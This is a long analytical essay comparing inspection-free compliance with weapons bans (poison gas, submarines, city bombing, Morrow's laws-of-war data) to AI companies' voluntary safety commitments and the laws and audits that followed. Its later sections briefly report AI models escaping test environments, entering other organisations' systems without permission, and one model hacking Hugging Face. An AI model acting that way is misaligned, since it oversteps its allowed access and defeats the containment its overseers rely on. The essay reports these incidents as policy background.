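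Their treatment of lasers has another gap. They class laser weapons as easy to tell from civilian equipment, but the ban on blinding lasers distinguishes between military lasers by what their designers intended. An outsider who recognises a laser weapon at a glance may still be unable to say whether it is banned.

With those reservations, the cases suggest that states can use their own means of detection instead of inspections when the banned object is large, slow to build and unlike anything in civilian life, and when the rule depends on features that an observer can see from a distance. These methods work badly when the object is small or resembles a civilian one, and worse when the rule depends on purpose. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should restrict behaviour instead of possession for the technologies that are hardest to monitor, since the effects of an act are easier to observe.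 But nobody can then respond until the damage has happened.

### What outsiders can see of an AI company

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the same category as biotechnology, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both will be built into many other products. This forecast goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only support or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors and communications. That exclusion would cover much of AI.

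Daley is more hopeful about the training of very large models, because a state could notice the data centre while training is under way. But seeing the building does not reveal what model its owner is training there, or whether the owner is training one at all. An American official described the same problem with nuclear plants in 1967, saying that outsiders could often find them but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". More efficient methods can also produce a more capable model with less computing, so the size of the site is a less reliable clue. Daley is also writing about governments, which have satellites and intelligence services. The customers, journalists and researchers who follow AI companies have far fewer means of detection.

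Most promises by frontier developers concern acts rather than objects, and some acts are much easier to see than others. A public model release is about as hard to hide as a battleship. Everyone can see when it happened and which company did it, and outsiders can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Published documents are also visible, and if a company promises a safety report with every new model, anyone can notice when one is missing. Readers who keep old copies of a company's policy can also spot changes to it.

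An internal test leaves no such trace. A report may state that staff tested a model for help with biological weapons, but a reader cannot tell how hard they tried or whether they left out an awkward result. The report resembles the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which show only that a government submitted them. Outside groups that score companies on their disclosures can grade only what a company chooses to publish. Outsiders can partly check a company's report by testing the released model, but the company may have tested a different version or added safeguards since its own tests.

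The security of stored models is even harder to judge. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, are files that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the company may not know about a theft. If no theft occurs, the public cannot tell whether the protection was good or the company was lucky. A known theft proves that the defences failed on that occasion, but it can show that they fell short of what the company promised only if the promise was specific.

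Tracing is a smaller problem for these promises than it was in Laos, because only the company itself could have released its model early or skipped its own test, just as only the Soviet army could have let anthrax out of its laboratory. It is harder to notice the act and to prove that it broke the promise. Proof depends heavily on the wording. If a company promises "We will publish our results before release," an outsider can check the dates, but "We will test adequately" sets no definite standard to check against, even if a former employee later describes the testing in detail.

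Use inside the company is the least visible of all. A developer can use a new model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time outsiders may not know that the model exists, and if they don't, they cannot ask whether the company is keeping its promises about it.

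## Reciprocity, clear rules and control of one's own side

Detecting a violation and tracing it to its source deters it only if someone can then punish the violator. Between countries already at war, the main threat left is to break the same rule in return. Between 1914 and 1945, governments tried to limit poison gas, submarines and the bombing of cities, but only the limit on gas held in the Second World War.

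### Poison gas

The first modern rule against gas failed quickly. The Hague Declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany fired shells filled with irritants that October and the following January, all with almost no effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that this was legal because cylinders are not projectiles. Within eighteen months, Germany, Britain and France were all firing gas shells, as the political scientist James Morrow recounts in *Order within Anarchy* (2014).

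The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war by any method but let states keep their stocks. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas, so in effect they promised only not to use it first.

Several powers made plans to use gas in the Second World War. Britain meant to use it if Germany invaded, mainly against captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no masks. The United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Neither invasion took place. Germany developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War, but did not use them in battle.

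Most victims of gas belonged to a side that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Bashar al-Assad later used it against his own people in Syria. Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and nerve gas in 1984. *Fear, Hope, and War* (Belanger, 2014) puts the number of Iranian soldiers killed by gas at 20,000.

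There were exceptions, but none led to general gas warfare. Morrow's book records that Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, which had gas of its own. Scharre and Lamberth mention a few incidents in Poland that may have been accidental or unauthorised. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from an American ship, which was carrying it in case the Allies needed to retaliate. General Eisenhower tried to keep the accident secret.

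### Why armies held back

Fear of retaliation is the best explanation for who used gas against whom, but it leaves some restraint unexplained. In 1944, Winston Churchill proposed gas attacks on German cities in response to the flying bombs hitting London. His military advisers opposed the idea, and he dropped it. By then they had less to fear from German gas because the German air force could do little over Britain, although even a few attacks on London could have done great harm.

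Morrow's book chapter *Assessing Variation across Issues* discusses two other explanations. Richard Price argued in 1997 that a taboo on chemical weapons grew out of an old fear of poison and became part of people's idea of civilised warfare. This may explain why governments singled out gas and not high explosive, which killed far more people. But the taboo did not protect Ethiopians or Chinese, and Britain was prepared to use gas first if invaded.

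Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares the limits on submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War. Legro explains restraint by military culture, arguing that armed forces fight in the ways they have organised and trained for. The limits on submarines broke down soon after the war began, and restraint in bombing lasted about a year. Britain's air force had built itself around long-range bombers before the war, whereas no major army had built its plans around gas. Morrow replies that law helps shape what armies practise. If officers neglected gas because they expected the ban to hold, military culture is partly a result of the ban.

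These explanations are compatible, and the low military value of gas makes each of them more plausible. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the total, and did little to decide the outcome. It was still somewhat useful because it forced the enemy to fight in masks, which restrict vision and breathing. A threat of retaliation, a sense of shame or an army's habits could each outweigh such a modest benefit. It is much less certain that they could have outweighed a decisive one, as the history of the submarine suggests.

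### Submarines

Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship had to warn an enemy merchant ship and provide for the safety of its crew before sinking it. Surface ships could do this, but submarines relied on surprise, were easy to sink once they surfaced, and had no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, and in February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. Britain had armed some of its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning might come under fire. Yet Britain assured the United States that these ships would never fire first. The United States proposed that both sides limit submarine attacks on merchant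 ships. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

The most effective pressure on Germany came from the United States, which was then neutral. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests over this and another sinking, Germany ordered its captains to warn passenger ships, and attacks on merchant shipping declined for the rest of the year. In January 1917 Germany lifted the limits, hoping to break the stalemate, and by April the United States had entered the war. German leaders had knowingly taken that risk because they thought they could win first.

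The London agreements of 1930 and 1936 again applied the old rules to submarines but did not solve the practical problem. In 1939 Germany announced that it would follow the rules. Within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a German captain sank the liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship.

### The bombing of cities

When the Second World War began, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on the understanding that their enemies would hold back too. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany immediately bombed Polish cities, arguing that Warsaw was defended and therefore a lawful target. Poland managed only one air attack on Germany in return.

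Germany was more careful with Britain, which had a large bomber force. Hitler told his air force not to provoke an air war, and later ruled that only he could order terror attacks in reprisal. Britain at first avoided targets on land. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began attacking oil, rail and industrial sites in German cities. The bombing was so inaccurate that people on the ground could not have told these raids from attacks on civilians.

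On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and accidentally bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany responded with the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each government believed it was retaliating against the other, and that neither had suddenly decided that bombing cities was in its interest.

Both governments feared retaliation, but that fear alone cannot have kept gas off the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth draw on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies can cooperate without negotiating. Schelling argued that enemies settle most easily on limits that both can recognise. "No gas" is such a limit, but "some gas", he wrote, "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances". A limit that allowed bombing only military targets raised similar questions. Leaders could also control gas more easily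 than bombing, because they could keep gas in central depots, whereas a single bomber crew that lost its way could break the rule against bombing cities.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have fared better. This is doubtful, because states valued both weapons far more than gas. Even in 1899, when hardly anyone foresaw how important submarines would become, the other delegates voted down Russia's proposal to ban them.

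### Compliance in twentieth-century wars

Three weapons in two wars are too few to separate these explanations. Morrow and Hyeran Jo compiled a dataset for *Compliance with the Laws of War* (2006) on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records how one side treated one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War.

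Morrow presented his results in a draft for New York University's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium* (2009) and developed them in his book. In the draft, 947 cases rest on evidence about what the side in question did, and they divide as follows:

- Full compliance (41%): no reported violations.
- High compliance (32%): minor violations, or occasional major ones.
- Low compliance (21%): frequent major violations by a side that still observed the rule at times.
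- No compliance (6%): major violations on such a scale that the rule no longer mattered.

In the book, as in the draft, chemical and biological weapons have the best average record and the treatment of civilians has the worst. Belanger's breakdown of the data by issue, excluding declarations of war, adds up to 61 cases of no compliance, the same number as in the draft.

Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. In a set of 1,066 cases, which counts each pair of enemies once from each side, the two were at the same level of compliance 54% of the time and within one level of each other 93% of the time. The second figure is high partly because most cases fall into the top two levels. If the 947 cases were paired at random, about 32% would match exactly and 74% would be within one level, both well below the observed figures.

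Two sides may behave alike without retaliating, since a long and bitter war may make both behave worse. Morrow and Jo dated each side's first violation where they could, but they judged its conduct on each issue across the whole war, so their data can't be used to trace how one violation led to the next. Morrow tried to correct for the effect of each side's conduct on the other's and still found reciprocity, though responses seldom matched the violations exactly. The data also don't measure how often deterrence worked, because two sides that both comply may fear each other or may simply not want to break the rule.

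### How stray violations spread

Morrow's explanation begins with a model in which individual soldiers from opposing armies meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to break a rule. A soldier's choice depends on what he might gain from breaking the rule, how much he would suffer if only his enemy broke it, and what he expects his enemy to do.

Suppose that when both soldiers keep the rule, neither loses anything, and when both break it, each loses 1. One of them finds the violation so repugnant that he would also lose 1 by breaking the rule alone. If he would lose 3 by keeping the rule while his enemy breaks it, he will break it once he thinks the chance that his enemy will break it is above one in three. If he would lose only 0.5, he will never break it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a soldier with no wish to commit a violation can commit one in self-defence.

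Morrow's book gives examples of both kinds of expectation. In Germany, an American medic put on his Red Cross bib, stood up in the open and fetched a wounded man with a wheelbarrow, while men on both sides shouted to hold fire. On the Pacific island of Peleliu, another American medic carried a carbine and wore no red cross, because he thought the symbol would only make him a target.

Governments face a similar uncertainty. They can see that enemy soldiers have killed prisoners, but often cannot tell whether those soldiers were following orders. If they retaliate too strongly, the enemy may treat the response as a new violation and retaliate. If they do nothing, the enemy's commanders have less reason to discipline their troops. Reciprocity should therefore work best when few people can break a rule, because any violation is then more likely to have been ordered.

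The issues in Morrow's data mostly follow this order. The table ranks them by average compliance and adds Belanger's counts of cases in which a side completely disregarded the rule.

| Issue, from best to worst average record | Who can break the rule | Cases of complete disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Only troops whose commanders supply the weapons | 8 of 205 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders | 0 of 71 |
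| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 9 of 162 |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots | 2 of 169 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 2 of 222 |
| Wounded enemies | Any soldier | 3 of 222 |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier | 19 of 222 |
| Civilians | Any soldier | 18 of 222 |

The counts in the last column fit the theory less well than the averages do. States completely disregarded the rule on chemical and biological weapons in about 4% of cases, more often than they did the rules on bombing, cultural property or the wounded. A clear rule may prevent small violations without stopping a government from breaking it outright, as Iraq did. Definitions may also explain part of the difference, since Belanger notes that the chemical and biological category includes large nuclear attacks and some incendiary weapons.

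The good average for chemical and biological weapons also comes partly from the method. Morrow and Jo assumed that any state could have made such weapons, and recorded full compliance wherever specialist histories mentioned no use. A country that had no gas and never considered making any therefore counts as complying.

Besides the number of people who can use it, gas differs from the other issues because it is less useful than bombing and carries more stigma. Civilians, unlike soldiers, usually cannot retaliate. Eight issues are too few to separate these influences. The worst violations were usually deliberate. A side's compliance was still high in about two thirds of cases where individual soldiers broke a rule on their own, but it was low or absent in almost three fifths of cases where violations were government policy. Discipline can keep individual violations from spreading, but it cannot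 stop a government that wants to break the rule.

Morrow's results give less support to the idea that clear rules matter. He expected states to retaliate more strongly against clear violations than against disputed ones. He found this difference when at least one of the enemies had not ratified the treaty, but not when both had, although only ten of the cases where both had ratified involved a real legal dispute.

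### Whether legal status matters

Scharre and Lamberth hold that a ban's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and the history of gas fits that view. Italy used gas in Ethiopia after it had joined the Geneva Protocol. The United States did not join until 1975, but it did not use gas in the Second World War.

Morrow found that when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded to each other's violations between 28% and 162% more strongly than in other cases, and full compliance was slightly more common. He argues that ratification lets each side know what to expect of the other and helps identify states that do not intend to comply. Japan signed the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but never ratified it. Early in 1942, under Allied pressure, it said it would apply the convention with the necessary changes, but it did not come close to doing so.

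The two views conflict less than they seem to. Before Morrow adjusted for other influences, he found almost no difference in compliance between states that had ratified a treaty and states that had not. Scharre and Lamberth's survey compares treaties with informal agreements, so it would miss an effect that appears mainly in how enemies react to each other. Morrow also does not think that states obey because the law is binding. In his account, a treaty works by shaping expectations, and the threat of retaliation enforces it.

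In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow found that democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more, while ratification made no difference to other governments' compliance. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record. Bombing accounts for about a third of that gap, because no treaty on it has come into force and democracies carried out most of the large bombing campaigns.

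It is harder to show that ratification causes any of this, since states that mean to comply are more likely to ratify. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, his review of the book, Adam Chilton reports that 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps in the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the 1929 convention, and the Soviet Union had not. Chilton treats this as the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument. But the Nazi leadership regarded the war in the east as a racial war of annihilation, and might well have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

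Chilton concludes that if ratification matters because it reveals what a state intends, pressing reluctant states to ratify makes it less informative. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 now have 196 parties, so membership no longer distinguishes one state from another.

### Restraint without a treaty

A government can also reveal its intentions by acting first. On 27 September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspectors.

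Conditions were unusually favourable. The Soviet Union's military alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved that summer, so short-range weapons there had lost much of their purpose. Both governments also worried that warheads might go missing as the Soviet Union broke up. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises about weapons for ground forces. The United States had no agreed way to check, because a warhead in storage is small and easy to hide. The withdrawals show that reciprocity can work quickly without a treaty when both sides want to give up the same weapons, but they are weak evidence that it would work for weapons that either side wants to keep.

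The political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, which states adopted in November 2022, has almost none of the features that helped the ban on gas. The more than 80 states that have endorsed it promise to restrict or refrain from using weapons such as bombs, shells and rockets in these areas, "as appropriate", when they expect the use to harm civilians. Each army judges for itself what is appropriate, and any unit with artillery or aircraft can get that judgement wrong.

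Explosive Weapons Monitor (2026), a research project run by campaigners, linked the forces of five endorsing states in 2024 and eight in 2025 to civilian harm from explosive weapons. The eight were Cambodia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Somalia, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States. The increase doesn't show that endorsers have become more careless, because civilian harm doesn't always breach the declaration and the count depends on which endorsers were fighting that year. South Korea may be included because its jets accidentally bombed one of its own villages during a training exercise in March 2025.

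The monitor attributes 56% of the more than 22,600 civilian deaths it recorded in 2025 to Israeli forces, and Israel is not among the endorsers it lists. The declaration offers its endorsers little reciprocity. Several of the eight were fighting armed groups, which cannot endorse a declaration between states, so they would not lose an enemy's restraint by breaking the promise.

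## Company promises to test, disclose and secure

Governments began collecting safety promises from AI companies in 2023. Much of the wording is as loose as that of the declaration on explosive weapons, and outsiders mostly have no agreed right to check compliance. Unlike a weapons ban, which forbids an act that someone may notice, most of these promises require a company to do something, such as run a test or guard a file, so the company can break them by doing nothing.

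### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking, and let outsiders do the same (developers call this red-teaming)
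- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark or trace AI-made sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand AI.

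In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked these promises against what the companies had published. They found that the three-page text of the promises gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. In the seventh promise, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children". A company could meet the commitment on children by blocking abusive images or by keeping young children off its chatbot.

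The scope was also narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could launch a model roughly equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, without having to test it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included a way to monitor what the companies did.

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as fake recordings of candidates. They promised to seek to detect such content on their platforms and to seek to address it appropriately, so a company that searched half-heartedly and found little could say it had kept its word.

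The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. The signatories included most of the large American developers and companies from France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised to hold back any model it could not keep below that level.

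The promise to publish is unusually easy to check, because it has a deadline and results in a public document. About ten of the 16 companies had published something by around the time the Paris summit opened, although Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, which it planned to finish within three months and finished after about six. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for companies that published nothing. They also let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could meet the deadline with a framework that required it to do little.

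### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They asked seven questions about the promise on public reporting, including whether the company had reported its model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. They looked only at material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two members of the team scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores. The two agreed on 76% of these, and the whole team settled the rest.

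Wang and colleagues report that companies scored an average of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September, but six of the seven were forum members, so the effects of signing early and of membership are almost impossible to separate. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, about the same as several of the September signatories. This suggests that signing early did not matter much in itself, though one company is weak evidence. The forum's members also tend to be larger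 or better funded, and journalists and officials watch them more closely.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The three indicators were describing security practices for weights, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Eleven of the 16 companies met none of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and only Anthropic said it had an insider-threat programme.

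### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. If eight of the 16 companies protected their weights well but only five of them described how, the study would record eleven zeros for security, including three for companies with good security.

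Some of the zeros on weights are even less informative. Several signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, and the promise covered only unreleased weights. Security staff also have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

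A positive score has the opposite weakness, because a company can earn it by describing one good step while doing something else that undermines the promise. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step to hold every company to the same standard.

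Events at OpenAI show what a study of published documents can miss. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported, from company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before one of the models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball's summary of the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives had called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. These events came well after the period that Wang and colleagues studied, so they do not contradict OpenAI's score of 83%. But no method that relies on a company's own publications would have detected them. Outsiders depended on someone inside the company to learn of them, as they had depended on an insider to learn of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

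### The comparison with Responsible Care

King and Lenox could say much more about the chemical industry's Responsible Care code because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners had joined. They followed the same plants over several years and found that joining brought no faster improvement.

No such comparison is possible for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues have scores only for companies that signed, and only for a single date. Their study can't show whether a company with a high score changed anything because of its promise. They suspect that the July signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments, which would mean the promises described existing practice.

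If so, the two industries attracted different kinds of companies. Responsible Care drew more polluting firms that needed to repair their reputations, while the first AI signatories seem to have been the companies that found the promises easiest to keep. In both cases, joining is weak evidence of whether a company will behave better afterwards.

In the 2000s the chemical makers' trade association stopped relying on its members to grade themselves and began requiring them to be certified by outside auditors. AI companies have also promised to bring in auditors.

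Companies can weaken their promises over time without breaking them. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a third-party review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols. A state has to give notice before it leaves the Mine Ban Treaty, but a company can change a purely voluntary commitment by editing a web page, and outsiders may notice only if they compare it with the old version.

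### The accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the systems meant to contain them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links these incidents to the wording of an agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September.

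The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. The White House calls the document both the Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
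2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duty, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, so compliance depends mostly on the stigma of breaking the accord.

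The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described it as a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

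A company that breaks its promise may face legal risk even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include making false public claims about safety testing. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. A stock market listing could add another risk, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it signed.

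### Hiring the auditors

The accord's biggest change from 2023 is the outside auditor. Leaders of three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were already discussing a more ambitious version, an industry body that would test advanced models before their release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine or expel stockbrokers, but the accord gives its auditors no comparable power.

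The September text set no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates and names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
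| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check on compliance | End of January 2027 |

These dates fix part of what was wrong with the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that each commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is competent, because Stan reports no deadline for finishing the audits, and the last of the five promises is only to "aim" for a meeting.

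Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. If the findings go no further, directors may learn what their staff have missed, but rivals, customers and governments will not learn from the audit whether the company is keeping its promises. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, an audit raises the chance of detection only if someone who can impose a penalty learns of the findings. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to avoid offending it.

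Confidential audits are still better than none. A court or regulator could later demand an auditor's written warning as evidence, and directors who ignored it would find it hard to claim they didn't know. Audits also increase the number of people who know about a problem and might speak out.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented a further set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that people from Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon spent three months drafting them with figures from government, universities and charities. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the main ideas are that AI should serve people and the environment, that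 its benefits should be shared fairly, and that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that helped organise the talks, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presents the principles as a way to head off "existential risks", but they provide little means of doing so. They have no enforcement mechanism and, according to Faisal, no list of signatories. Even voluntary promises usually have signatories. If a company later lets a model make a life-or-death decision, critics can say that this conflicts with the principles, but they can't show that the company signed them. The principles may still influence what people in the industry consider respectable, which is often how stigma starts, but they are too general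 for anyone to establish a violation.

### Promises that became law

Three American states have made some of these promises compulsory for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do voluntarily, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

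Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Companies that keep their promise under the September accord will have had about a year of practice before Illinois requires audits.

Under the California and New York laws, failing to publish a framework is a violation that anyone can notice, whereas a company that published nothing about its tests might still have kept its promise under the White House commitments. California also makes it riskier to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement is closer to the notice that states give before leaving a treaty, although it allows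 the company to change first and explain afterwards.

If every large AI developer has to report the same kinds of failure, incident reports could eventually let researchers compare companies and track them over time, as emissions data did for the chemical industry. The data would be flawed, because a company that monitors its systems well may report more incidents than one that monitors poorly.

The laws let companies decide most of what they must do. California requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, but the developer decides how demanding it is. The duties may not last, because members of Congress have tried more than once to override state AI laws. For now, the laws have some influence beyond the penalties they impose. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack cites the California law to argue that a company cannot escape responsibility on the grounds that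 its model acted autonomously.

### Did companies keep the visible, cheap promises more often?

If promises without inspection work as weapons bans do, companies should keep them more often when they give up little by complying and outsiders can see when a promise is broken. The table applies that idea to seven of the 2023 promises. The last column comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other entries are judgements.

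| Promise | Cost to the company | Can outsiders notice a failure? | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | None; it is also advertising | Yes | 16 of 16 companies |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | Low | Yes | 15 of 16 |
| Mark or trace AI-made sound and images | Moderate | Mostly, by examining the output | Average of 84% among the eight companies with such models |
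| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Low in money | Yes | Average of 34% |
| Test for every danger listed | Time before release | No | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | Moderate | Rarely | 2 of 16 |
| Protect model weights | High | Usually only after a known theft | Average of 17% |

The results fit well because of the study's method. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a promise that companies can keep in private was bound to score lower. The low scores for testing and security may reflect a lack of public evidence, poor compliance or both.

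A fairer test compares promises that are equally visible. All seven indicators on public reporting concern documents that anyone can read, so secrecy can't explain the differences among them. Every company described what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Fewer reported weaknesses. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not get the points for reporting its model's limitations or the uses it was suited to. Among these promises, companies seem to have favoured the ones that helped them sell.

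Rewards for reporting flaws fit less well. Such a programme is cheap for a large company and easy for outsiders to see, yet half of the companies scored zero. One explanation is that the main deterrent is what outsiders might find. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that many companies' policies leave independent researchers at risk of legal action, which discourages them from looking. This explanation is plausible, but one can find a hidden deterrent behind almost any low score after the fact. No company scored on supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI, which should also have been cheap, visible and good for its image. However, the wording was so vague that the zeros may have more to do with the indicator than with the companies.

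Companies did better at marking AI-made content than its cost would suggest. An industry coalition had written a common technical standard for it. Six of the eight companies concerned sat on the coalition's steering committee, while Apple stayed outside the coalition and scored zero. The six therefore had a clear rule they had helped to write, and a mark is more useful to each company if the others adopt it too.

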